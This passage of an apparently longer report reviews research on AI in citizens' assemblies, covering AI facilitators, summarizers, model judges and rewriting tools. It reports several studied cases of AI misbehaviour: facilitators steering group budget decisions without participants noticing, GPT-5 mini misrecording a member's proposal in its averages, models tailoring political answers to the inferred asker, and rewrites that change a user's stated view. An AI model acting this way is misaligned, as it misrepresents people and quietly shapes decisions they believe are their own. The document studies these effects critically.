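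Outsiders can also examine a mini-public's work before it takes effect. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a blog post in defense of selection by lot, suggests pairing a randomly selected chamber with an elected one, so that the public can scrutinize legislation when it reaches the elected chamber. An AI company could similarly publish an assembly's proposal and answer objections before adopting it. But this scrutiny would be worth little if the public saw only an AI-written summary of the debate.

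Lafont discusses a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, in which people accepted an assembly's decision more readily if they saw its members as like themselves. They wanted members who were like them on the issue at hand, but they also wanted members from the opposing camp. In an assembly on chatbots, people who avoid chatbots would presumably want others like them among the members. Lafont answers that such perceptions can't determine whether a decision is legitimate, but they may affect whether anyone listens to it.

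### Whether AI tools build or weaken the ability to deliberate

People also learn to deliberate by doing it. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* examines whether technology leaves people better or worse at deliberating. It lists seven "deliberative muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Vulnerability includes sharing feelings and tolerating conflict, and collaboration means moving from individual reasoning to a shared judgment.

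A tool is complementary if people keep the ability it trained after they stop using it, and competitive if the ability declines. DemocracyNext follows the researcher David Krakauer in calling the abacus complementary, because people who trained on one can still do arithmetic without it.

DemocracyNext thinks organizers can automate transcription and translation with almost no harm to these abilities. Having AI write a first summary for participants to question does some of their work for them, but may be justified if time is short. Handing AI the facilitation, or the work of making sense of what people said, removes the activity that makes the exercise deliberation.

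By this standard, the Habermas Machine has mixed effects. Members practice forming and criticizing opinions, but they get no practice in dialogue and leave much of the work of reaching a shared judgment to the machine. But someone too shy to speak in a meeting might reason more in writing. DemocracyNext also accepts that a tool can weaken one ability and free people to develop another, as calculators did for mathematics. A group that doesn't have to draft a text might spend the time on its hardest disagreement.

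There is little evidence on how AI mediation affects citizens' reasoning. Studies have found that people who take part in assemblies become more tolerant of others' political views and more engaged in politics. But researchers have not tested many of the AI tools for such effects, so DemocracyNext reasons mostly from how the tools work. A direct test would have some groups use an AI mediator for several sessions while others wrote their own statements, and then ask every group to write a statement without help.

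The hardest case is a tool that produces a measurably better recommendation, which participants understand but could not have produced themselves. DemocracyNext doesn't think there is a single answer. Caution is especially important when deliberation is meant to check AI values, because people who can approve a good text but can't write one depend on AI to put their objections to AI into words.

### What would remain if the mediator were perfectly accurate

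A mediator that never misrepresented anyone and favored no side would remove the circularity from the mediation, but not from the views members brought to it. It could also fix part of the essay problem by reporting that, of the 120 members who supported the rule, 70 wanted students to have a human reader and 50 worried about mistakes.

The 70 and the 50 would still not have had to answer each other. The 50 might have changed their minds after hearing from a student whose best essay no person ever read, or the 70 might have changed theirs after hearing a teacher describe grading 200 essays in a weekend. An accurate report of what people think can't show what they would have thought after such an exchange.

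People outside the assembly would also be in much the same position as before. They could trust that the text expressed the members' views without knowing whether they shared the members' values. If they read the reasons for the rule, they could start to judge it for themselves, which is how Lafont thinks mini-publics should work. Revel and Pénigaud similarly want AI-written syntheses to help people reflect on their own views alongside those of others.

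This objection does not imply that the assembly's verdict is wrong or depends on the AI's values. Lafont accepts that deferring to others may be beneficial and denies only that it is self-government. An assembly with an accurate mediator could therefore give a company good evidence that its chatbot should not grade essays. But the company would still have to justify the rule to the students and teachers it affects, and citing the vote would not be enough to answer their objections.

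## Whether AI facilitators change what groups decide

Perfectly accurate mediation is hardest to achieve in a live discussion, where an AI facilitator speaks while members are still making up their minds. A recap or a question might change the decision without anyone noticing, because members never see how the discussion would have gone without it. Researchers can test for this effect by randomly assigning groups to discuss with or without a facilitator and comparing their decisions.

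### Dividing a charity budget

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues had 879 participants divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. Like the team behind the Habermas Machine, the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Participants met in anonymous groups of three for three rounds, and each round covered three of the charities. In each round, members privately divided a budget, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout, so members had a reason to compromise.

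The researchers ran two studies. In one, 204 participants had a different model as facilitator in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. Each model had the same short instruction to help the group agree on exact percentages. In the other, 675 participants had Gemini as facilitator in two rounds and no AI in one, in random order. One version of Gemini recapped the discussion. The other watched for problems, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons, and mostly responded with questions. Both versions had instructions to stay neutral and not to introduce ideas.

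The AI facilitators did not reliably increase agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points without AI, 31.8 points with the recapping facilitator and 26.4 points with the questioning one. These differences could easily be due to chance. There was also little room for AI to increase agreement, because at least half of the discussions without it ended in complete agreement.

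The groups' decisions did change, however. The Global Fund for Women's share of a round's budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points lower with the recapping one. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was a third, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. Parisi and colleagues call this algorithmic steering. Steering here means a change in a group's decision that comes from the facilitator and not from the members' own reasons.

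The shares in each round add up to 100 percent, so the average shift across all nine charities is always zero and could not have shown the effect. Researchers have to look at each charity separately, which gives them more chances to find a difference by accident. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5 percent significance test even if facilitation did nothing.

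The result for the Global Fund for Women is stronger, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. But members of a group often finished with nearly the same split, so a test that treated them as independent would overstate the evidence. Each comparison involved only about 75 groups per condition. Parisi and colleagues designed the experiment to measure agreement and describe the analysis of steering as exploratory. A new experiment that named the charity in advance would be a much better test.

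### How a recap could move money

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators turned unusual proposals into anchors, which are numbers that people start from and don't move far enough away from. In a fast chat, an unusual proposal might get no reply. If the facilitator repeats it in tidy percentages and asks what everyone thinks, the group starts to discuss it, and it may seem more legitimate than it did when one person typed it.

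One published transcript shows what this can look like. A participant suggested giving 40 percent to each of two animal charities and 20 percent to a charity that houses orphans. Another had split the money evenly between the animal charities, but added "I can definitely change". Gemini pointed out that the even split could leave the orphans with nothing and asked whether the group wanted that. After the first participant offered to go along with the even split, Gemini formally proposed it and asked each member in turn to confirm it. All three had accepted it within 90 seconds of its first mention. The group might have reached the same decision anyway, since all three preferred the animal charities from the start and Gemini did ask whether anyone wanted to argue for the orphans.

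In another discussion, GPT-5 mini opened by proposing three ways to split the money and labeled the one that gave half to aid for Sudan "urgent need". One participant picked that split. Later the model averaged everyone's proposals, but it recorded one member's proposal as giving 40 percent to a rainforest charity, although that member had just written "20 for rainforest". The correct average would have given Sudan 52 percent instead of 45. Time ran out four seconds after the model posted its figures, so nobody could object.

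Anchoring doesn't fully explain the results. Groups shifted more with the facilitator that asked questions than with the one whose job was to recap. Repeating unusual proposals also wouldn't move money in one direction unless the proposals were lopsided. If some groups had a member who wanted to give the Global Fund for Women everything and others had one who wanted to give it nothing, the effects of repeating their proposals would mostly cancel out over many groups.

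The facilitator's requests for reasons may instead have brought out members' own doubts. In one discussion without AI, a participant called the women's charity "too vague" and wanted to know what the money was for. If members changed their minds because of more doubts like this, the deliberation worked as intended and the facilitator didn't steer them. We can't tell which happened, because the experiment measured where the money went but not why each member moved it.

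Either way, the shift didn't require a facilitator that took sides. DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine for bias by looking for statements that leaned toward one answer, but a recap can influence a group through what it repeats, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

### Choosing a professor

The best evidence that AI facilitators can improve decisions comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. The task was a hidden profile, a standard exercise in which members can find the best option only by combining what they each know.

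Each candidate had ratings in ten areas, and the researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four, while B and C had three each. All three members saw the ratings in four areas, and each also saw the ratings in two areas that the others could not see. One member saw three exceptional ratings for A, another saw three for B and the third saw three for C, so each started with good evidence for a different candidate.

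Some groups had no facilitator. Others had GPT-5, which wrote either to the whole group or to each member privately. The system checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds and rated how useful each of three interventions would be on a scale from 0 to 100. It stepped in only if the highest rating was above 70:

- A summary listed the ratings that members had mentioned so far, since people lose track of so many details.
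- A nudge encouraged a quiet member to contribute, because that person might hold a rating nobody else had seen.
- A devil's advocate message made the case for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

The model did not know the candidates' ratings beyond what members mentioned in the chat, so it could not simply lead them to the right answer. But when it addressed the whole group, its instructions listed the areas each member had private information about. The organizers of a citizens' assembly don't have such a list, so a facilitator there would find it harder to ask the right person.

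Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) unanimously chose the correct candidate. With either form of facilitation, 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) did. Groups with the shared facilitator also revealed more of the private ratings for the correct candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without AI.

Facilitated groups were also much more likely to be unanimous, whether they were right or wrong. Córdova and colleagues report that the odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high with private messages as without AI, and 4.75 times as high with the shared facilitator. With 46 groups in each condition, these figures correspond to 23 unanimous groups without AI, 37 with private messages and 38 with the shared facilitator. Subtracting the correct decisions gives the wrong ones:

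| Outcome | No AI | Private messages | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and correct | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Facilitation produced more correct decisions mainly because many more groups reached a unanimous decision. About a third of unanimous decisions were wrong in every condition, so wrong unanimous decisions also rose slightly, although an increase this small could be due to chance. Unanimity alone was therefore about as good a reason to trust a group's decision with AI as without.

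Some of the groups that chose correctly may also have agreed without enough evidence. In 11 of the facilitated groups, no member could tell by the end of the discussion that A had more exceptional ratings than both rivals. Six of these groups still chose A unanimously, compared with one of eight such groups without AI. The numbers are small, but they suggest that part of the improvement came from a push toward agreement rather than better use of information.

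### Why facilitation can help one decision and distort another

A facilitator that repeats one member's contribution can have opposite effects in the hiring and charity experiments, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. In the hiring task, a rating that only one member has seen is evidence the whole group needs, so repeating it helps the group find the right answer. In the charity task, a split that only one of the three members wants is a preference, and repeating it may give it more than a third of the influence.

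The tasks also differ in what researchers can measure. They can count the groups that agreed on the wrong professor because they know who the right one is. Nobody knows the right share for the Global Fund for Women, so Parisi and colleagues can show that a facilitator changed the decision but not that it caused an error. The decisions of groups without AI aren't a reliable standard either, since three strangers typing for five minutes can overlook a good cause. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help on tasks with no correct answer.

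Questions about AI values usually involve both facts and preferences. Suppose an assembly is discussing whether chatbots should remember past conversations. A nurse reports that patients hide symptoms when they think someone is keeping a record. Another member wants chatbots to forget everything, whatever the benefits of memory. A facilitator that returned to the nurse's point would give the others evidence they lacked. Returning just as often to the other member's demand would give extra weight to one person's values, though both would look like conscientious recaps in a transcript.

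A devil's advocate has a similar problem on questions of values, because the facilitator has to choose one objection from a great many, whereas a group choosing among three candidates has only two alternatives to its favorite. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which a bot added arguments that a group had missed. The bot widened the discussion even when participants knew it was an AI. The topic was whether to use AI in healthcare, so the bot's standard for a "missing" argument could influence which criticisms of AI people considered.

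Two other experiments on political questions found little movement in any one direction. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports two live studies with 894 adults and a facilitator instructed to stay neutral. Participants moved toward the motions they discussed by a small amount, 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and some of that shift may have come from what other members said.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people reflected on an issue with an AI before discussing it with others. Their opinions moved in the same direction as those of people who prepared without the AI, but their groups converged more. The charity study found nearly the opposite, with agreement unchanged and the direction shifted. One reason for the difference may be that the AI was used only before the groups met, so it could not repeat or rank members' proposals. The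 result is reassuring about overall direction, but an average can hide shifts on particular issues, as it would have in the charity study.

### Comparisons with human facilitators

A human facilitator can also influence a group, so the fairest test of an AI facilitator would compare it with a human one. The charity and hiring studies didn't include this comparison. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) did, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had five members, who spent ten minutes choosing which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and the rest had either GPT-4o or a sixth participant as facilitator.

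GPT-4o was better than human facilitators at getting people to share what they knew. Its groups mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator and about 2.5 more than groups with a human one. It addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for human facilitators. In 61 percent of its groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 47 percent of human-led groups.

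The additional facts did not lead to better decisions. The best city won in 31 percent of groups without a facilitator, 21 percent of those with the message, 30 percent of those with a human facilitator and 23 percent of those with GPT-4o. These differences could be due to chance. If the groups led by GPT-4o had decided by counting the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63 percent would have chosen the best city.

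Several differences could explain why facilitation helped in the hiring task but not in the city task. All five members started with information that favored the same wrong city, so nobody had an initial reason to disagree. GPT-4o also wrote to the group every 90 seconds, whether or not the group needed help, and had no instruction to argue for an alternative. The best city was also less clearly correct than the best professor. Alsobay and colleagues gave every good or bad fact the same weight, but a group could reasonably care more about transportation than about humidity, which makes the task somewhat closer to a question of values.

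The human facilitators were ordinary participants with brief instructions, so the study doesn't show how AI compares with professionals. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a Finnish trial that did use human moderators in a deliberative poll, but compared them with a much more limited automated moderator. In the trial, 671 Finns discussed two proposals on drug policy and two on fuel prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to meet in person with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on Stanford's online platform with the automated one.

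*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes Stanford's moderator, which manages the discussion and leaves the content to the participants. It runs a speaking queue, limits turns to 45 seconds by default and prompts people who have been silent for about three minutes. By design, it never summarizes, rephrases or takes a position. It influences content mainly through some prompts that mention the argument a group has discussed least, taken from briefing material that people approved in advance. Stanford's November 2025 forum on AI agents used the same platform.

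Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that opinions moved toward a more liberal drug policy and more sustainable fuel pricing in all three settings. Gelauff and colleagues report that a later trial in Nepal mostly produced the same result. This is good evidence that software can take over timekeeping and turn-taking without changing the general direction of a deliberation. The Finnish study is less useful for detecting small effects. With about 220 people in each setting, support for a yes-or-no proposal could easily differ between settings by 5 percentage points by chance, which is roughly the size of the shift in the charity study.

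The Finnish results also aren't evidence for using a facilitator that recaps the discussion, such as a chatbot that summarizes every few minutes, because the Stanford platform doesn't provide recaps.

### Whether participants notice

At the end of the charity study, participants chose their favorite of the three kinds of round, and they favored the ones with an AI facilitator. People who cared most about the outcome were especially unlikely to prefer the rounds without one. Those who liked the recaps mostly praised their structure, and those who liked the questions said they led to deeper thinking. Many in both groups also said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive.

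The transcripts don't show more equal participation. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality by the variance in how many messages each group member wrote. It was 2.22 without AI, 2.39 with the recapping facilitator and 2.14 with the questioning one. This is practically no change, even though the questioning facilitator invited quiet members to speak 251 times. The three people together wrote slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present, about 14 instead of 15. In the study that compared models, GPT-5 mini wrote almost six times as many words as the whole group.

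People can feel included because someone acknowledges what they said, even if they don't speak more often. But in the survey after each round, participants rated the statement that they "felt heard and understood" an average of 4.5 out of 5 without AI and 4.4 with it. The sense of inclusion appears in their explanations of which round they preferred, but not in these ratings.

The evidence suggests that participants' trust and approval would not have revealed the steering. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with or without AI, and participants were just as satisfied in the conditions where money had moved away from the Global Fund for Women. Parisi and colleagues go further and conclude that participants trusted the process more when the facilitator was influencing the outcome, but their surveys had no questions about trust.

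Participants' ratings were a poor guide to the quality of decisions in the other experiments too. In the hiring study, people rated the shared facilitator above the private one on all eight questions about the facilitator, but groups were correct equally often with either one. In the study with human facilitators, members thought GPT-4o was better than the humans at drawing out and summarizing information, but the groups it facilitated did not make better choices.

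People who only imagine AI-facilitated deliberation are more skeptical of it than participants are. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports on a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Those who learned that AI would facilitate a deliberation were less willing to join and expected it to be worse. An organizer who surveyed the public beforehand and the participants afterwards could therefore get opposite answers, and neither would show whether the facilitator changes what groups decide.

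*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a more direct test, a randomized experiment under way in Finland in which about 400 students deliberate on the use of AI in higher education. The researchers vary whether AI helps the students learn about the issue and whether it helps combine their viewpoints, and they measure attitude change and trust. The results could show whether attitudes and trust change together when the question is about AI itself.

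An ordinary citizens' assembly has no comparison group. It meets once, usually with the same facilitation for everyone, so even a careful observer could not tell whether its verdict would have been 5 points different without the AI.

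## Whether models' political and moral leanings enter summaries

A summary is easier to check than a live facilitator, because anyone can compare it with the original comments. The comparison can reveal omissions and tilt. Suppose 100 residents comment on whether a chatbot should answer questions about welfare benefits. Seventy like the idea because the benefits office closes at four, 20 worry about wrong answers, and ten say they need a person because they struggle to read. A model might omit the ten. Or it might include all three groups but tilt the summary by writing that supporters "point out" the short opening hours while critics "fear" mistakes, which makes the supporters sound better informed.

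A model with no political leaning can still leave out rare views, because they are easy to drop from a short text. A summary can also favor one side by accident. But if a model's summaries keep favoring the same side, they have a directional bias, and a leaning in the model could be the cause.

### What audits find

In most audits of political leanings, researchers give a model a questionnaire and place its answers on a left-right scale. They often find models left of center, but newer studies show that the result depends on how political leaning is measured.

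*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two measures using Swiss politics. For the first, Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views, then compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models all landed close together, to the left of the parliament's center, and generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens.

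The second measure used 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Eight leading models read a short official summary of each proposal and voted yes or no. This time, most of the models agreed more with center and center-right parties than with others. On the questionnaire, the models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the Centre party, but on the referendums it was 22 points lower. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

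Some of the models may tend to reject change in general rather than favor conservative positions. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing Swiss parties support change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will seem further to the right. In an assembly on AI, this tendency could matter more than a partisan leaning, because most recommendations would change something.

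The language of the questions also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 percent of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only 50 percent. Mistral's model answered yes on 17 percent of proposals in German and 82 percent in Romansh, although it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions. Eight models are a small sample, and some may have learned the referendum results in training, though that would not explain why a model's answers changed with the language.

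A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports on 30,990 answers from six models. The main test used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. This share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

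The models seem to assume that an unidentified asker wants a left-leaning answer. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they gave this as the asker's preference 75 percent of the time, and they described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of their answers. A model might instead treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. Under both explanations, a score from a single audit is not enough to predict how the model will behave for someone else. A company and a consumer group could give the same model the same comments and receive different summaries, though the study tested only answers to survey questions.

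An average score can also hide a model's leaning on a particular issue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many of the models looked moderate overall because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative positions on others. An assembly usually considers one topic, so an organizer who picked a model for its moderate average could still get one with a strong leaning on that topic.

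### Whose views summaries leave out

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small and others, 2023) raised the concern about omission before most of the models in these audits existed. In its experiments, models could help moderators by summarizing conversations, but models at the time could read only a limited amount of text at once and might neglect minority views.

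In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DeliberationBank to study the risk to minorities. They collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs, refugees and how AI had changed their lives. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary. They judged how well it represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The model had not summarized the raters' own opinions, so a low rating for representation could mean that nobody in the original group shared the rater's view.

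Zhu and colleagues used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to compare 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores ranged only from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. They improved as the number of opinions being summarized rose from 10 to about 100, then leveled off.

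To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented those who said yes less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. On tariffs, having an unusual opinion could reduce how well a summary represented someone about as much as having the worst of the 18 models write it instead of the best, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

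The researchers also used software to find unusual opinions on all ten questions. On average, these scored 0.036 lower than the rest, while groups picked at random differed by 0.001. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because a short summary can't give a view held by three people as much space as one held by 200, and some unusual opinions may have been off the subject. The scores also come from DeliberationJudge's predictions, not from the people whose opinions the models summarized. But the gap appeared for every model, so switching models would probably not remove it.

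Zhu and colleagues found no consistent effect of comment order on summaries when they tested it directly with two models and up to 1,000 comments. Their introduction had warned that a summary might favor comments that the model reads first or last.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) found a different result in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, in which five models summarized 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Most of the models represented some speakers less well because of when they spoke. Two small models left out many speakers in the middle of a debate entirely, while speaking order affected GPT-5's summaries least.

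The difference may come from what the models had to summarize. Many people make similar points in a consultation, so a model that skims the middle of a long list will probably find the same views elsewhere. A summary of a parliamentary debate must also report who said what, so other speeches can't make up for one the model skips. Order could still matter in a consultation if comments sharing a view were grouped together, for example if an advocacy group's members all wrote on the same afternoon and the list was sorted by time.

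Cunningham and colleagues distinguished omission from misrepresentation by checking each summary speaker by speaker. A second model read the summary and reconstructed what it attributed to each speaker, and the researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech. Anything missing from the reconstruction was an omission, and anything the speaker never said was a misrepresentation.

Common measures of summary quality can miss these faults because they compare whole texts. In an invented debate about buying doughnuts, a summary that swapped the positions of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72 on one such measure, higher than a fair paraphrase, which scored 0.62. Checking each speaker separately put the paraphrase ahead, 0.56 to 0.50.

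Members of left-of-center parties fared better in the summaries, mainly because the models left out more of what other members said. This is the most direct sign that a political leaning may enter summaries through omission. The comparison accounted for when members spoke but not for how long or how clearly, so those differences might explain some of the gap.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not fix the problem. Summarizing each speech first and then combining the results reduced the effect of speaking order, but the differences between parties remained. An organizer who wants to guarantee that every group appears in a summary would therefore need a method that enforces it.

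### How summaries tilt the views they include

News summaries offer a cleaner test of political slant because researchers can balance the articles a model is given. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on equal shares of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A smaller AI model, trained to recognize political slant, estimated how much of each summary was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. A perfectly balanced summary would have a third of each.

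None of the 13 models came close to this. Centrist content made up only 4 to 22 percent of the summaries, depending on the model. Right-leaning content outweighed left-leaning content for ten of the 13, and reached 66 percent for the largest Gemma model. The smallest Qwen model leaned left, with 54 percent left-leaning content. Models usually look left of center on questionnaires, so a questionnaire seems to be a poor guide to how a model summarizes.

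The slant detector may have caused part of the pattern. If it rarely labels short texts as centrist, every model will seem to leave out centrist views, and if it classifies plain reporting as right-leaning, most models will seem to lean right. Each article's label came from its outlet's reputation, but a left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral report. The differences between models are more reliable, since the same detector assessed all of them. The models tested were fairly small ones that anyone can download, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

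The order of the articles made no significant difference in any of 195 statistical tests, and larger models were not reliably fairer than medium-sized ones. Telling models to be fair had mixed effects on political balance, but in all three model families it led them to mention fewer of the people and organizations in the articles. An organizer who asks for a more balanced text could therefore get one with more omissions.

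Commercial products did better in a larger study of single articles. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features of three web browsers. The researchers rated the slant of the articles and summaries with a language model whose labels they had validated. The summaries reduced slant far more often than they added it. Around 30 percent of slanted articles received a less slanted summary, and about 95 percent of neutral articles received a neutral one.

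However, the browsers softened slant unevenly. They made 41 percent of articles favorable to Republicans more neutral, but only 23 percent of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35 and 33 percent. At these rates, someone who read summaries of 100 articles favoring Republicans and 100 attacking them would see about 59 favorable summaries and 77 hostile ones. The summaries would tilt against Republicans even though the articles were evenly divided and the browsers mostly reduced slant.

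This may come from how the articles are written rather than from a leaning in the models. After reading examples, Xia and colleagues suggest that articles may express support and hostility differently. If praise consists of glowing adjectives and criticism consists of reported events, a summary that keeps events and cuts adjectives will remove more praise than criticism.

The same thing could happen in a deliberation, where people differ in how they write. The browsers toned down the anger in 56 percent of angry articles, but anger can be part of what a person wants to tell an assembly. A mother might write that she is furious with a chatbot that encouraged her daughter's eating disorder. If the summary says that "some parents raised concerns about health advice", it includes her view but greatly weakens it, while a calm comment about the benefits of chatbots would lose little of its force.

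### When one model grades another's summary

When there are too many comments to check a summary by hand, organizers may ask a second model to grade it. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had general-purpose models and people rate the same summaries using the same guidelines. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation did not exceed 0.4 on any of the four qualities. At 0.4, a model's ratings would account for only 16 percent of the variation in people's ratings.

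Larger models agreed with people more than very small ones did. DeliberationJudge did best, with an average correlation of about 0.48, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some disagreement is unavoidable because people with different opinions will rate the same text differently. Newer models may also be better judges than those in the study.

Weak agreement matters most when a judge's grades determine which text people see. Suppose a model writes 16 summaries and a judge picks the one it grades highest. If the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.35 with people's ratings, and both were normally distributed, people would on average rate the chosen summary about 0.6 standard deviations higher than one picked at random. With a judge that agreed perfectly with people, the difference would be nearly 1.8 standard deviations, so the weaker judge would lose most of the benefit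 of writing 16 summaries.

Averaging the grades of several models would reduce random errors, but not errors that models tend to share. In the consultation about welfare benefits, a model might leave out the ten people who struggle to read, treating their problem as unrelated to chatbots. A similar model would probably not detect the omission and could give the summary full marks. The low correlation alone doesn't show whether the judges' errors were random or shared.

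Huang and colleagues had the largest model in each family choose the fairest of the summaries written by that family's models. This improved one measure of balance for Llama and made almost no difference for Qwen. For Gemma, it improved one measure and worsened most of the others.

A model can be a good judge of a narrower question, such as what a text attributes to a particular speaker. Cunningham and colleagues asked three experts to check what their second model had extracted from the summaries, and the experts rated the extractions accurate 96 percent of the time. This task is easier than deciding whether a text represents someone fairly, and a person can quickly verify the answer. An organizer could therefore have a model list the comments that have no counterpart in a summary, then ask the people who wrote them whether they agree that their comments are missing.

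### From a leaning to a decision

None of these studies follows a model's measured leaning through a summary to the outcome of a real deliberation. For a leaning to change an assembly's verdict, it would have to affect the summary, the summary would have to affect the members, and enough members would have to change their votes. Some evidence supports the first step, though the leanings that audits measure are only weakly linked to the tilt of summaries. In the charity experiment with AI facilitators, groups' decisions shifted, but the experiment did not measure a leaning that could explain the shift.

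Aldahoul and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model's measured leaning changes people's attitudes. In their randomized experiment, voters discussed a policy issue with a model. Across all conversations, voters' attitudes moved toward the model's measured position by an average of 3.5 percentage points, but this effect came from the conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Without such instructions, the researchers detected no influence, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

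This is good evidence that an ordinary conversation with a model does not simply transfer its leaning to the user, but it is weaker evidence about summaries. Someone who talks to a chatbot knows that the answers come from a machine and can argue with them. A member of an assembly reads a summary to learn what other people think, and may trust a slanted sentence as the view of hundreds of fellow citizens. The history summaries that shifted readers' opinions also suggest that the result may not apply to summaries of a deliberation.

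Moral leanings are harder to trace than political ones. The tests of political slant sorted texts by party or by left and right, but many disagreements about AI values don't follow party lines. Supporters of the same party may disagree about whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving user by imitating a dead relative. Machidon and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than people did about which moral principles made an action wrong. If a model organized comments about the chatbot around the principles it treats as most relevant, such as honesty and harm, it could leave out the objection that the dead deserve respect, and a test for political slant would not detect the omission.

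## Whether AI rewriting changes what deliberators say and think

Unlike a summary, which combines comments people have already written, a rewriting tool changes one person's comment before anyone else reads it, so the other participants have no original to compare it with. Suppose a man writes to an assembly on chatbots, "My dad talks to it every night now and I don't know how I feel about that." He clicks a button to improve the comment, gets "AI companions offer older people real comfort, though families should stay involved," and submits it because it sounds better.

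If an AI rewrites a participant's sentence so that it supports AI companions when his original didn't, he may come to agree with the new sentence, which carries his name. A facilitator could discover the mistake by asking him what he thinks, unless his belief has changed to match the text.

Organizers still have a good reason to offer such tools. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that deliberative forums often favor formal reasoning over storytelling, and argues that language models could turn personal stories into structured arguments that decision makers understand. This could help people with relevant experience who don't write the way officials do. But the tool gave the man with the lonely father a conclusion he hadn't yet reached himself.

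### What editing does to the text

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether AI models preserve people's opinions when editing their writing. They gave nine models human-written texts on 13 topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and Donald Trump. They asked the models to turn some of the texts, which were one-sentence arguments, into social media posts, and to improve others that were already Twitter posts. The requests were ordinary, such as to make a post more engaging, and the researchers also told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

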